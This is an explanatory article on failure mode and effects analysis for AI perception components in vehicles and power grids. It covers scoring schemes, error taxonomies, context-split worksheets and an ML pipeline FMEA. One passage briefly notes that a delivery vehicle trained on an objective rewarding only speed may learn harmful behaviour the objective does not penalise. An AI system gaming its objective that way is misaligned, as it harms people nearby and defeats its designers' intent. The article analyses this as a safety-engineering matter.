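# Failure mode and effects analysis and design for reliability in AI-enabled vehicles and power grids

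## How failure mode and effects analysis works, and what learned components change

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list in a worksheet how each part of a system can fail, what would cause the failure, what would follow from it and what they will do about it. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2019), a body of car makers and their suppliers, describes FMEA as the industry's most common method of risk analysis. Engineers devised it for parts such as valves, relays and brake hoses, which fail in a few ways that stay the same from year to year. They now also apply it to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

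Learned components matter most for safety in cyber-physical systems, where software senses and controls physical equipment. In a car that brakes for pedestrians, for example, a camera films the road, a neural network identifies the people in each image, and other software estimates whether the car is about to hit one of them and, if so, applies the brakes. An electricity grid is also a cyber-physical system, though it may span a continent. It stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. If consumption exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its nominal 50 or 60 cycles per second, sensors detect the drop, and control software raises the output of power stations and batteries. Grid operators also plan hours ahead, often using forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine from models trained on past records. The neural network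 and the forecasting models learn from data how to recognise pedestrians and predict demand, rather than following rules that a person wrote.

### The worksheet

Failure mode and effects analysis began in the American military. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates it to 1949 and credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s. NASA, which the Department of the Army's *Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (2006) credits with originating the method, did not exist until 1958. The fullest early account is a military standard, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The department has since cancelled the standard, but the Army manual still recommends it in substance. The standard's scope section excludes software.

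An analyst starts by drawing the system as connected blocks and deciding whether to break it down to the subsystem, the circuit board or the single part. Each block is an item with a stated function, and its failure modes are the ways it can fail to perform that function. The Army manual's example is a pump, which can move no water, too little water or too much. To keep analysts from overlooking modes, the Department of Defense gave them a checklist to apply to every output: the item operates too early, fails to operate on time, operates intermittently, fails to stop, loses its output or delivers a degraded one.

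The analyst then identifies the causes and effects of each failure mode. For the pump, a cause might be a dead motor or a loss of power. The analyst traces the effects upwards, from the item to the next level of the system and then to the system as a whole. Whether something counts as a cause, a mode or an effect depends on which level is being analysed. For example, a cracked solder joint is a failure mode for the firm that makes a camera's circuit board, but a cause for the firm that makes the camera.

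The row also records current controls, which are the measures that already prevent the cause or would reveal the failure. The team then scores the row, decides whether to act, names a person responsible and a deadline, and scores the row again once the work is complete. The analyst assumes that each failure is the only one in the system. The Department of Defense made one exception, requiring the analyst to also consider the effects of a second failure if the first could not be detected.

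Suppliers to both German and North American car makers used to have to use two sets of scoring tables, according to VDA QMC's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2023), a white paper from the quality centre of the German car industry association (VDA). In 2019, AIAG and VDA merged their manuals into a single handbook with seven steps: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. The steps apply to both design FMEA, which examines the product, and process FMEA, which examines how a factory makes it.

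### Three scores and their product

Each score is a whole number from 1 to 10. Severity rates the effect, with 10 for a danger to life. Occurrence rates how often the cause arises. Detection runs against its name: a 10 means that the planned checks would almost certainly miss the problem. In a design FMEA those checks are tests before release. Traditionally the team multiplied the three to get the risk priority number:

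RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

*Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) multiplies example scores of 5, 3 and 6 to get 90, and advises working on a row that scores 900 before one that scores 30.

These scores are ordinal, like finishing places in a race. They give an order but not the distances between ranks. In one traditional occurrence table, a 2 stands for one failure in 150,000, a 4 for one in 2,000 and an 8 for one in 8. Moving from 2 to 4 therefore doubles the RPN while the failure rate rises 75-fold, and moving from 4 to 8 doubles it again while the failure rate rises 250-fold. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from the field of particle radiotherapy, concludes that a phrase like "twice the risk" has no formal validity here and that averaging several raters'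 scores is also unjustified. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out a further defect in the severity scale, whose ten steps run from annoyances through lost functions to danger as if these were all amounts of one thing.

In practice the damage shows up as ties and reversals. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN at all, and many of them arise in a dozen ways or more. Barsalou gives three rows that all come to 100:

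| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |

In the table, a potentially fatal failure that testing usually catches has the same RPN as a trivial one that happens constantly. The two should not have equal priority, so the ranking is wrong even if the RPN is meant to measure priority and not risk, as it is according to the nuclear waste analysis.

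In the previous American manual, AIAG (2008) already suggested that teams not use the RPN as their primary means of assessing risk. Under the older practice, according to Quality Digest (2020), any severity of 9 or 10 needed attention regardless of the RPN. The 2019 handbook went further and replaced the multiplication with action-priority tables, in which a team looks up its combination of scores to find a priority of high, medium or low. Severity carries the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. A high priority means that the team must act or justify in writing why its present controls suffice. SAE International (2021) added the same method to its own FMEA standard.

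Barsalou simulated 10,000 rows of scores to see how the change affects workload. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a common but much criticised threshold for action, while 3,199 had a high action priority. The two lists also contained different rows, since 249 of the high-priority rows had an RPN below 100. Acting on medium-priority rows as well as high-priority ones eliminated the reduction in workload. Real worksheets do not contain evenly spread random scores, so the proportions in a given firm will differ, but the reordering follows from the tables themselves.

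The tables fix the arithmetic, but they still depend heavily on someone's occurrence score. As Barsalou reproduces them, a failure with severity 10 and occurrence 1 is low priority no matter how poor the tests are. A team that believes a fatal failure will practically never happen can therefore leave it alone, even if that belief is wrong.

### Related methods

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds to FMEA a ranking of failure modes by severity and probability together. Where data exist, engineers can calculate a criticality number for each mode as λ × α × β × t, where λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that this form leads to a given loss, and t is the operating time. Suppose a connector fails once in ten million hours, half of its failures are open circuits, every open circuit disables the camera,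 and a car runs for 8,000 hours in its life. Then about 4 cars in 10,000 will lose their camera this way. Without a failure rate, the team cannot calculate this number and relies on judgement instead.

Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) gives each failure mode a rate and splits that rate into the part that automatic self-tests would catch and the part they would miss. Its most useful output is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests would miss.

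A fault tree works in the opposite direction from FMEA. The analyst names one unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and works down to the component failures that could cause it. The analyst joins these with OR gates, where any one failure is enough, and AND gates, where all must happen together. The Army manual recommends fault trees for failures that need more than one thing to go wrong, which FMEA mostly leaves out because it assumes one failure at a time. If two independent failures each have a probability of one in a thousand, an AND gate joining them gives a probability of one in a million. That figure is far too low if one cause can produce both failures (a common-cause failure). Engineers can also start with a tolerable rate for the top event and use the tree to set a maximum failure rate for each component.

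These methods are part of design for reliability, a practice in which a team sets a reliability target at the start and chooses parts, margins, analyses and tests to meet it. The team tries to find the weak points before customers do.

### A broken connector and a missed pedestrian

Consider two rows from a worksheet for the braking car, with invented scores.

| Entry | Camera connector | Pedestrian detector |
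|---|---|---|
| Function | Carry images to the braking computer | Locate people ahead early enough to brake |
| Failure mode | Open circuit | No detection of a person who is there |
| Cause | Vibration and corrosion wear out the contact | Training data held too few scenes like this one |
| Effect | Automatic braking switches off and a warning lamp lights | The car does not brake and may hit the person |
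| Current controls | Vibration and salt-spray tests; signal check while driving | Tests on recorded and staged scenes; the driver |
| Severity | 6 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 2, from field returns | Depends on where and when people drive |
| Detection | 2 | Depends on whether the tests included such scenes |
| Action | Better seal, locking clip | More night-time data, a second sensor, limits on use |

The connector fits the method well. Its contact wears out by a physical process that engineers can speed up on a test bench, and the maker can count broken connectors in cars brought in for repair. When the connector breaks, the image disappears and the car's electronics detect the loss immediately. Engineers call this a random failure because nobody can predict which car it will affect next, although the rate across a large fleet is steady or changes with age in a known way.

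The upper half of the detector's column is also fairly easy to fill in, and the difficulty starts with the entry for occurrence. The Department of Defense's 1980 checklist applies almost unchanged, since a detector can respond too late, flicker, or report a person who is not there. In 1980, causes already included design defects as well as physical and chemical processes.

A trained network does not wear out, but given the same image, it will miss the same pedestrian every time, in every car that uses it. Engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning that it is built into the design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Ordinary software bugs are also systematic, as is a connector fault caused by the designer's choice of the wrong plating. The computer that runs the network can still suffer random failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025)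 separates the two kinds in a fault tree for a braking alert that relies on a learned sign detector, with one event for random hardware failure and another for insufficient performance of the learned component.

Programmers can usually identify the condition that triggers an ordinary bug and fix it, but they can rarely do this for a learned detector's errors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several reasons why such detectors err. The image may be ambiguous, especially at a distance, in low light or in fog. The training data may have gaps or wrong labels, and training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. A network may also rely on a coincidental feature. For example, one network distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect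 and that engineers must design the rest of the system to allow for its errors.

An experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, shows how odd triggering conditions can be. Researchers drove three 2023 car models at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing a track, varying the dummy's clothes and using three levels of lighting. Two of the three models struck it in most runs, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*. IIHS warned in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that the reflective clothing people wear for safety may make them harder for automatic braking systems to recognise. The researchers tested whole braking systems, so the results don't show whether the detector or a later step failed. Still, an analyst listing conditions such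 as dark coats and heavy rain could easily have left out reflective jackets.

### Where the frequency comes from

The detector can have a failure rate even if its response to each image is fixed, because the images it receives depend on surroundings that vary by chance. If P(c) is the probability that an encounter with a pedestrian happens in conditions c, and m(c) is the share of pedestrians the detector misses in those conditions, then the overall miss rate is the sum of P(c) × m(c) over all conditions.

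Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 by night. If a driver meets nine-tenths of all pedestrians by day, the detector will miss about 1.1 per thousand overall. If a driver meets half of them at night, it will miss about 5 per thousand, almost five times as many, even though the detector is identical. Real crash data show a similar pattern. Earlier IIHS research, summarised in Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. A camera connector also degrades more in some climates than in others, but an engineer can allow for that with a harsher test and a margin.

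The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. The operational profile adds the probability of each kind of input in actual use, which corresponds to P(c) in the sum above. Both drivers in the example may stay entirely inside the operational design domain, but their operational profiles differ. So a statement that a detector "works on city streets by day and night" is not enough to determine its failure rate.

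To stay inside its domain, a system has to perceive its surroundings correctly. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but the car needs a camera to detect darkness and fog, and if a learned component interprets the images, it will sometimes be wrong. Staying inside the domain doesn't rule out surprises either, because new kinds of vehicles and objects appear on roads there too.

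Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those in its training or test data. The National Academies distinguish three sources: the system enters a part of its domain that the training data covered thinly, the developers trained it on simulations that differ from the real world, or cases that used to be rare become common. As an example of the third, a power grid's demand forecasting model may have been trained on data from years when few homes had solar panels or electric cars. As both spread, the evening peak changes shape and the model's errors grow, even though the model itself hasn't changed. An occurrence score that was accurate when the model was released would then no longer be accurate.

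All this makes the priority tables fragile for the detector. If a failure has severity 10 and the team trusts its tests enough to rate detection 4, the tables as Barsalou reproduces them make it low priority at occurrence 3 and high priority at occurrence 4. A change in where customers drive could change the occurrence rating by that one point.

A lamp lights when the connector breaks, but neither the driver nor the maker learns of it when the detector misses a pedestrian who is standing safely on the kerb. For undetected failures like this, the Department of Defense told analysts to consider a second failure, which here would be a driver looking elsewhere. The 2019 handbook has a supplement for failures in use, which replaces the detection score with a monitoring score. Under a correction in the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), a team should enter the worst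 score, 10, if there is no monitor or if the monitor and the response to it come too late. The limit is the shortest time the malfunction can last before a hazardous event. At 25 miles per hour a car covers 30 metres in less than three seconds, and within that time a monitor has to recognise that the detector has missed someone, which is nearly the same task as detecting the person.

Engineers can supply a sensible function, failure mode and severity for a learned component through discussion. The remaining entries depend on facts from outside the design office, namely how often the failure happens, where it happens and whether anyone would notice it. Any test, experiment or service record offered as evidence has to supply those facts.

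## Worksheets that analyse the trained component

An analyst can work out how a pump might fail from what it is for. A pedestrian detector is harder to break down because nobody wrote rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so an analyst has none to check one by one. But the detector's output has a fixed format, with a class, a position and often a speed for each object, and analysts can ask how each entry could differ from what is on the road.

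### Guide words for a detector's output

Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to examine what could go wrong in pipes. They combine a property of the flow, such as pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to prompt questions about possible failures. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) applies the guide words to the model of the surroundings that a vehicle's perception software passes to its planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. The planner has nothing else to check this model against, so even a faultless planner can steer the vehicle into a person missing from the model.

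They dropped "before" and "after", because the order in which objects enter the model makes no difference, and added "intermittent" because of experience with real malfunctions. Several of the words overlap, and together they yield six main failure modes:

| Failure mode | Guide words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No, less, part of | Pedestrians at a crossing, partly hidden by trees or another person |
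| False object | More, as well as | A Tesla's screen showed a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Wrong class | Other than | A Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light |
| Wrong position or motion | More, less or reverse, applied to a number | The output has a pedestrian walking towards the car, not away from it |
| Late output | Late | Uber's software identified a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact |
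| Unstable output | Intermittent | The same software kept changing the pedestrian's class |

The last two examples come from the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, and at one point it predicted that she would travel along the turning lanes rather than across the road. Software that kept the record might have handled the same changes of class. The effect of an unstable output therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses it, as well as on the situation. Molloy and McDermid consider the cloud truck probably harmless, since it disappears as the car drives on, but a false amber light could make the car slow down when the driver behind does not expect it.

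The boundaries between these failure modes are partly a matter of convention. To count errors, testers first match each detection to a real object. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes benchmarks that allow a match only within a set distance, for example 2 metres. Under that rule, a detection 1.9 metres from the pedestrian is a position error, while one 2.1 metres away counts as a missed pedestrian plus a false detection. Two teams with different thresholds would therefore fill in different worksheet rows for the same output.

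The duration of an error also matters, since a car can usually tolerate failing to detect a pedestrian in a single image but not for two seconds. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) simulated each error, such as a wrong velocity or a ghost obstacle, in two forms: one lasted for the whole 20-second scenario, and the other came and went, lasting at least a second each time.

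Molloy and McDermid also filled in a worksheet for a camera-based system that keeps a car centred in its lane. They chose guide words over control-loop hazard analysis, which they think suits whole vehicles better. Each failure mode has separate rows for motorways, A roads (British main roads) and urban streets. If the software reports more lane markings than there are, a car on a motorway may wander across the lanes, and a car on an A road may cross into oncoming traffic.

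The causes vary much less, and almost every row repeats the same few, such as a faulty camera, incorrect interpretation of the camera's data, or surroundings that obscure the markings. A neural network's errors belong under "incorrect interpretation", but an engineer can't tell from that phrase what to fix. The worksheet has no column for likelihood.

### Extending the car industry's list

The 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) examines how well this list fits a system with a learned component.

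Campean and colleagues found that the fit depends on the type of output. A continuous output, such as a distance in metres, can be too large or get worse over time, whereas a categorical output, such as a speed limit from a fixed set, can only be right, wrong or missing. They therefore drop "degraded" and "exceeding" for categorical outputs and classify every wrong value as "partial function". That label is awkward for a sign reader that reports 120 km/h instead of 60, an error that *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) notes in its own FMEA could cause dangerous speeding.

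They also add an eighth category, "early function". Engineers could already record an early output as unintended or intermittent, but teams might choose different labels, and a separate category helps them remember to consider it.

Late outputs are harder to classify. A correct speed limit that arrives late could count as an intermittent failure if the car can make up for the delay, or as no function at all if it can't. But an engineer who classifies it this way is judging the effect while still naming the failure mode, which may bias the later assessment of effects. Campean and colleagues want the specification to state the timing target and the grades of lateness in advance.

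Campean and colleagues' case study is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match. Drivers of cars that already have this feature complain of harsh braking when the system reads too low a limit, and of speeding when it misses a sign. The sign reader outputs the limit and the distance to the point where it begins to apply. The researchers analyse these outputs separately because the distance can be right when the limit is wrong. "Exceeding function" has no meaning for the limit, but for the distance it means that the system places the sign farther away than it is.

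The researchers conclude that the categories worked well, but they were applying their own list to a feature they had picked, and they stopped at the failure modes, before analysing effects or assigning scores. The study shows that the list can describe a sign reader's failures. An experiment with different teams would be needed to test whether the list makes their worksheets more consistent, which is one of its stated benefits.

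### From a wrong class to a hazard

Neither list ranks the errors. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's main functional safety standard, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki argued that faults in a learned component can only raise its error rate, so it has one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Because most software also fails this way, they saw no need for a different failure analysis.

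Two years later, *A safety analysis method for perceptual components in automated driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019) introduced classification FMEA, which divides that one failure into many. Czarnecki sets out the method step by step in his lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*.

The analyst starts with a confusion matrix, a table with an object's true class in the rows and the reported class in the columns. With three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and other), the matrix has nine cells, six of them errors, so the analyst can review every error without having to think them up. Czarnecki adds broader classes for cases in which the network is unsure, such as one that covers both pedestrians and cyclists and another that covers anything. Without them, the analyst would have to deal with every combination of probabilities the network might assign to the classes.

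The first two columns below contain some of Czarnecki's cases. The others illustrate how a planner might respond and at what cost.

| True object | Reported class | Possible response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian or cyclist | Leave room for either | A little time |
| Pedestrian | Anything | Slow down until the class is clear | Some time |
| Pedestrian | Road | Drive on | Collision |
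| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Expect faster movement along the lane | Possible collision |
| Statue | Pedestrian or cyclist | Slow down | Some time |
| Mannequin | Pedestrian | Stop for nobody | Time, and perhaps a rear-end collision |

To find the effect of an error, the analyst compares what the driving policy (the rules by which the planner chooses manoeuvres) prescribes for the reported class with what it prescribes for the true class. The analyst then rates the difference separately for added risk and for lost progress. Without the progress rating, a car that stops for everything would have the best score. Hoss and colleagues explain that a correctly classified pedestrian has an "incurred severity" of zero, and that the analyst can't work out the other values without knowing the planner's policy.

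The case study applied this to road users. Salay and colleagues defined a hierarchy of classes, a perception module and a driving policy, rated each deviation from the policy, and entered the ratings in the confusion matrix. Engineers can use the matrix to decide which confusions to reduce first. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the method as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. The risk levels depend on both the network and the policy. If engineers changed the policy so that the car slowed for every unclassified object, the risk levels in the "anything" row would fall even though the network had not changed.

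Results from ordinary benchmarks support tracing errors through to the planner. According to Hoss and colleagues, detectors in a public competition would have ranked significantly differently if the organisers had scored each error by its influence on the planned path instead of using the usual average precision. Evidently, a detector can make fewer errors than another but affect the planned path more.

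A confusion matrix treats each classification separately, so it cannot show that a pedestrian's class keeps changing, as Herzberg's did. Czarnecki proposed related methods for positions and for object detection. In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), Czarnecki and Kuwajima analysed sequences of errors over time, tracing them back from hazardous vehicle behaviour.

### Rating the limitations of neural networks

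In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) start with weaknesses that neural networks have in general. They take five limitations from an earlier taxonomy and apply the ISO 26262 hazard analysis to each. The system they analyse is a camera-based perception module in a car with level 3 automation, where a human must take over on request, or level 4, where no human has to.

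| The network lacks | Hazard | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It misses objects in unfamiliar conditions and the car hits them | Reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios |
| Efficiency | Slow processing delays braking or steering | Outputs within safety-critical deadlines |
| Explainability | Developers cannot check or debug the network, so failure modes stay hidden | Perception failures that engineers can monitor and trace |
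| Plausibility | Impossible outputs, such as floating pedestrians, trigger wrong manoeuvres | Plausibility checks on outputs |
| Robustness | Deliberately altered inputs cause misclassification | Robustness against manipulated inputs or surroundings |

ISO 26262 uses different scores from FMEA. Severity rates the injury, exposure rates how often the car is in a situation where the failure could cause harm, and controllability, whose worst score is C3, rates whether someone could still prevent the harm. Together, the three scores determine how rigorously engineers must develop the component.

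For poor generalisation, Pavlitska and colleagues based severity on a fatal injury and exposure on adverse driving conditions. They rated controllability C3 for slow processing because no driver could override it in time, for poor explainability because the driver would not know about the malfunction, and for poor robustness because a level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. Implausible outputs got a milder C2 because the driver might regain control, so that rating makes sense only at level 3, although the assessment covers levels 3 and 4.

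Pavlitska and colleagues also ran a security analysis, rating how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it would be. One threat they rated high risk is a sticker that makes the network classify a vehicle as empty road. Implausible outputs matter more here than in the safety analysis, because an attacker could provoke them on purpose. They acknowledge that they based all the risk levels on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

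The main gap is that exposure measures how often a car drives in bad conditions, not how often the network misses something there. More expert raters would not fill it. ISO 26262 deliberately leaves the failure rate out of this step because the step is meant to set how good the component must be before anyone has built it. The resulting goals also contain no numbers, so a team can't test whether detection is "reliable" until someone specifies an acceptable miss rate.

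### One occurrence score for every context

A standard FMEA requires a frequency, and analysts have applied it to learned components without changing the scoring. *Assessing the Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Safety* (Berezutskyi, 2025) analyses an accident at a food factory, where a worker doing maintenance entered the working area of a robot arm without stopping the packaging line. The AI system that ran the line failed to detect the worker, who suffered a hand injury. In the worksheet, "failure to detect worker presence" has severity 9, occurrence 6 and detection 5, for an RPN of 270, the highest of the three rows.

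Berezutskyi attributes the failure to the difficulty of recognising people in complex poses, in certain protective clothing or behind obstacles. A worker standing in full view and one crouching behind a conveyor presumably have very different chances of detection, but a single rating of 6 covers both. The 6 is an expert's adaptation of typical values, meant for preliminary ranking. The same ratings of 9, 6 and 5 appear in the article's general table of AI failures, so the details of this accident don't seem to have affected the estimate.

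The table below gives invented figures for the pedestrian detector from the braking car, now installed in a fleet of delivery vans that work mostly by day. A miss means that the detector fails to report a person in time to brake. Severity is 10 throughout. The occurrence scores are rounded up and follow the traditional table, in which a 3 stands for 1 in 15,000 and a 5 for 1 in 400. The priorities follow the 2019 tables.

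| Context | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contexts in one row | 100% | 1 in 17,000 | 3 | 4 | 120 | Low |
| Day, dry, person in full view | 90% | 1 in 150,000 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| Night, dry, person in full view | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 4 | 4 | 160 | High |
| Rain, person in full view | 4% | 1 in 15,000 | 3 | 6 | 180 | Medium |
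| Person partly hidden | 1% | 1 in 400 | 5 | 7 | 350 | High |

With a single row, the team could leave the detector as it is, but after the split two rows have high priority. They cover 6 percent of encounters but about 85 percent of the misses. In the single row, easy daytime encounters had diluted those misses. The two rows also call for different work, perhaps a thermal camera for night driving and a lower speed beside parked vans for partly hidden people. The rain row has medium priority mainly because the tests are poor (detection 6), so the sensible first step is to test more in the rain. The action-priority tables rank night above rain, the reverse of their order by RPN.

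The split works only if each occurrence score measures the miss rate within its context. If the team instead scored night misses as a share of all encounters, the rate would be 5 percent of 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 40,000. The occurrence score would then be 3, and the night row would drop from high priority to low. With this scoring, a team could make almost any failure look rare by dividing its contexts finely enough. The drawback of scoring within contexts is that a situation the vans hardly ever meet can get high priority. Keeping each context's share of encounters in a separate column helps, much as ISO 26262 separates exposure. If the vans then switched to evening deliveries and met 30 percent of pedestrians on dry nights instead of 5 percent, the overall miss rate would triple to about 1 in 5,500, but the team would only have to update the shares.

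Each row also needs its own data. Suppose a cruder detector, again with invented figures, misses 75 of 1,500 pedestrians (5 percent) in ordinary test scenes and 2 of 50 (4 percent) in crowded ones. The observed miss rate is slightly lower in crowded scenes, but the upper limit of its 95 percent confidence interval is about 14 percent, compared with about 6 percent for ordinary scenes, so crowded scenes could well be harder. A worksheet that gave both contexts the same occurrence score would hide how much less certain the estimate for crowded scenes is.

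The number of rows also grows quickly. Four levels of light, four kinds of weather and three degrees of concealment make 48 rows for a single failure mode. Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion" in their method and suggest choosing a suitable level of detail and noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result. For the vans, it would be reasonable to split a context only where the miss rate, the effect or the remedy is likely to differ.

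### What a completed worksheet proves

A completed worksheet is good evidence that a team considered the failures in it and assigned controls to them. An outsider can also use guide words or a confusion matrix to spot some omissions, such as a detector with no row for late output. The worksheet does not prove that the controls work, and it is not evidence of the failure rates. The vans' worksheet would look the same if the true miss rate at night were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 2,000.

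A worksheet does not prove that its list of failure modes is complete. Guide words cover a detector's outputs fairly well, because a list of objects can be wrong in only a limited number of ways. They help much less with identifying the conditions that cause the errors, such as the reflective clothing in the IIHS tests. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) contains an FMEA-like table for a pedestrian detector that links types of error to weaknesses in the network, their causes and countermeasures. It recommends combining such a table with working backwards from failures found in testing to their causes.

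In ISO 26262, the rating QM (quality management) means that a part needs only normal quality control and no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that teams often exclude learned components with this rating from rigorous safety evaluation. The rating covers hazards from malfunctions, but a learned component can also contribute to a hazard by performing poorly when nothing has broken.

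A worksheet may list a correct cause that arises from steps it does not cover. Berezutskyi lists an "insufficient training dataset" as a cause of the missed worker, but the dataset was insufficient because of how people chose, collected and labelled the images. An FMEA of the trained component starts after those steps, whereas a process FMEA, such as the one in Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), examines them.

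## Worksheets that analyse how the component was built

A process FMEA goes through the production of a part step by step. For a brake hose, one row might cover cutting the rubber and another crimping on the metal end. Neural networks are also built in steps. People decide what data they need, record and label it, train a network on it, test the network and install it in cars. A mistake in any of these steps can end up in the finished network. Engineers can look for the mistake in the step itself, even if they could never find it among the network's millions of parameters.

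The comparison with a factory is limited because a development team makes one network and copies it into every car. A mistake in the process therefore reaches all of them, whereas a badly set crimping machine might spoil one hose in a thousand.

### Hazards along the life cycle

Pereira and Thomas (2020), in *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, divided the life of a learned component into five phases: requirements, data management, model development, testing and deployment. They listed 22 hazards across the phases and illustrated them with a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory floor.

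Several of these hazards arise in one phase and cause harm in a later one. Engineers start by choosing a formula, the objective function, and training adjusts the network to get the best result on it. If the formula rewards only fast delivery, the vehicle may learn harmful behaviour that the formula does not penalise. Pereira and Thomas point out that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. Engineers also decide early how confident the network must be before the vehicle acts on its output. If they set that threshold badly, wrong outputs pass unnoticed once the vehicle is in service.

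Unlike a process FMEA, the list doesn't rank the hazards or assign a control to each, so a team could not use it to decide what to fix first.

### The eleven steps of the ML FMEA

Torc, a self-driving truck developer, published its machine-learning FMEA (ML FMEA) in 2025. Five of the six authors worked at Torc, and the sixth, Bodo Seifert, at the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland. They released the worksheet as a free template with failure modes, causes and controls already filled in. The method has eleven steps, and the table gives one example for each step.

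| Step | Possible failure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Slow requests leave the network with last season's data | State the season, place and time of day |
| 2. Collect data | Too few kinds of scene | Sample widely, including rare events |
| 3. Ingest data | Camera and radar timings disagree | Time-stamp the data and compare sensors |
| 4. Validate data | A dirty lens distorts the images | Compare readings with a recorded baseline |
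| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values | Standard cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | The network fits its training data too closely | Train and test on different subsets in turn |
| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant features reduce accuracy | Find and remove them |
| 8. Analyse model | Reliance on a single metric | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | No way to undo a bad release | Software that can return to an earlier version |
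| 10. Validate model | Test data derived from the training data | Independent test data |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift and track safety indicators |

Validation comes after deployment. In Torc's 2025 webinar, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Paul Schmitt explained that deployment here means moving the network from the cloud, where memory is almost unlimited, to the vehicle's own processor. Engineers have to reshape the network to fit, so they need to check it again before it goes on the road.

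For deployment, Torc also advises against letting a network keep learning in service, because nobody would have tested what it learns there. Pereira and Thomas had warned that a car that drives only in the dark for a while could adapt to darkness and get worse at driving by day.

Most of the template's columns come unchanged from an ordinary process FMEA, including the guide words, the three scores and the owner. In the four that Torc changed, the process step became a step in the machine-learning pipeline, the failure mode became a failure of the model, the cause became a mistake in the pipeline, and the current control became an established good practice. The paper matches the new cause column to the old effects column, probably by mistake, since the template has a separate column for effects. Torc also kept the risk priority number, which the 2019 handbook had already replaced.

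Some of the template's ready-made controls don't fit the causes they are listed against. For incorrect scaling of the data, it offers automated feature engineering, in which software creates new input variables. For inadequate feature engineering, it offers documentation, which helps engineers trace a mistake but does not prevent it. The paper likewise recommends automatic tuning as a remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm. In the webinar, Schmitt gave better remedies, which were understanding the problem, documenting the data's characteristics, and comparing two or three models. Torc suggests using the template as a checklist, but a team that does so should first ask whether each control would work against the cause beside it.

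### Two completed rows

The rows below apply the template to the braking car's pedestrian detector. The steps, general causes and controls come from Torc, but the details and scores are invented.

| Entry | Data preprocessing | Model validation |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline step | 5. Preprocess data | 10. Validate model |
| Guide word | Missing | Incorrect |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing | False sense of the model's reliability |
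| Cause | Poor handling of missing values: a script deletes every scene that lacks a distance reading | Dependent test set: it shares drives with the training set |
| Effect | The car hits someone in the rain whom the detector missed | The maker sells a car whose detector misses too many people |
| Current control | Standard cleaning procedure | Separate data set for validation |
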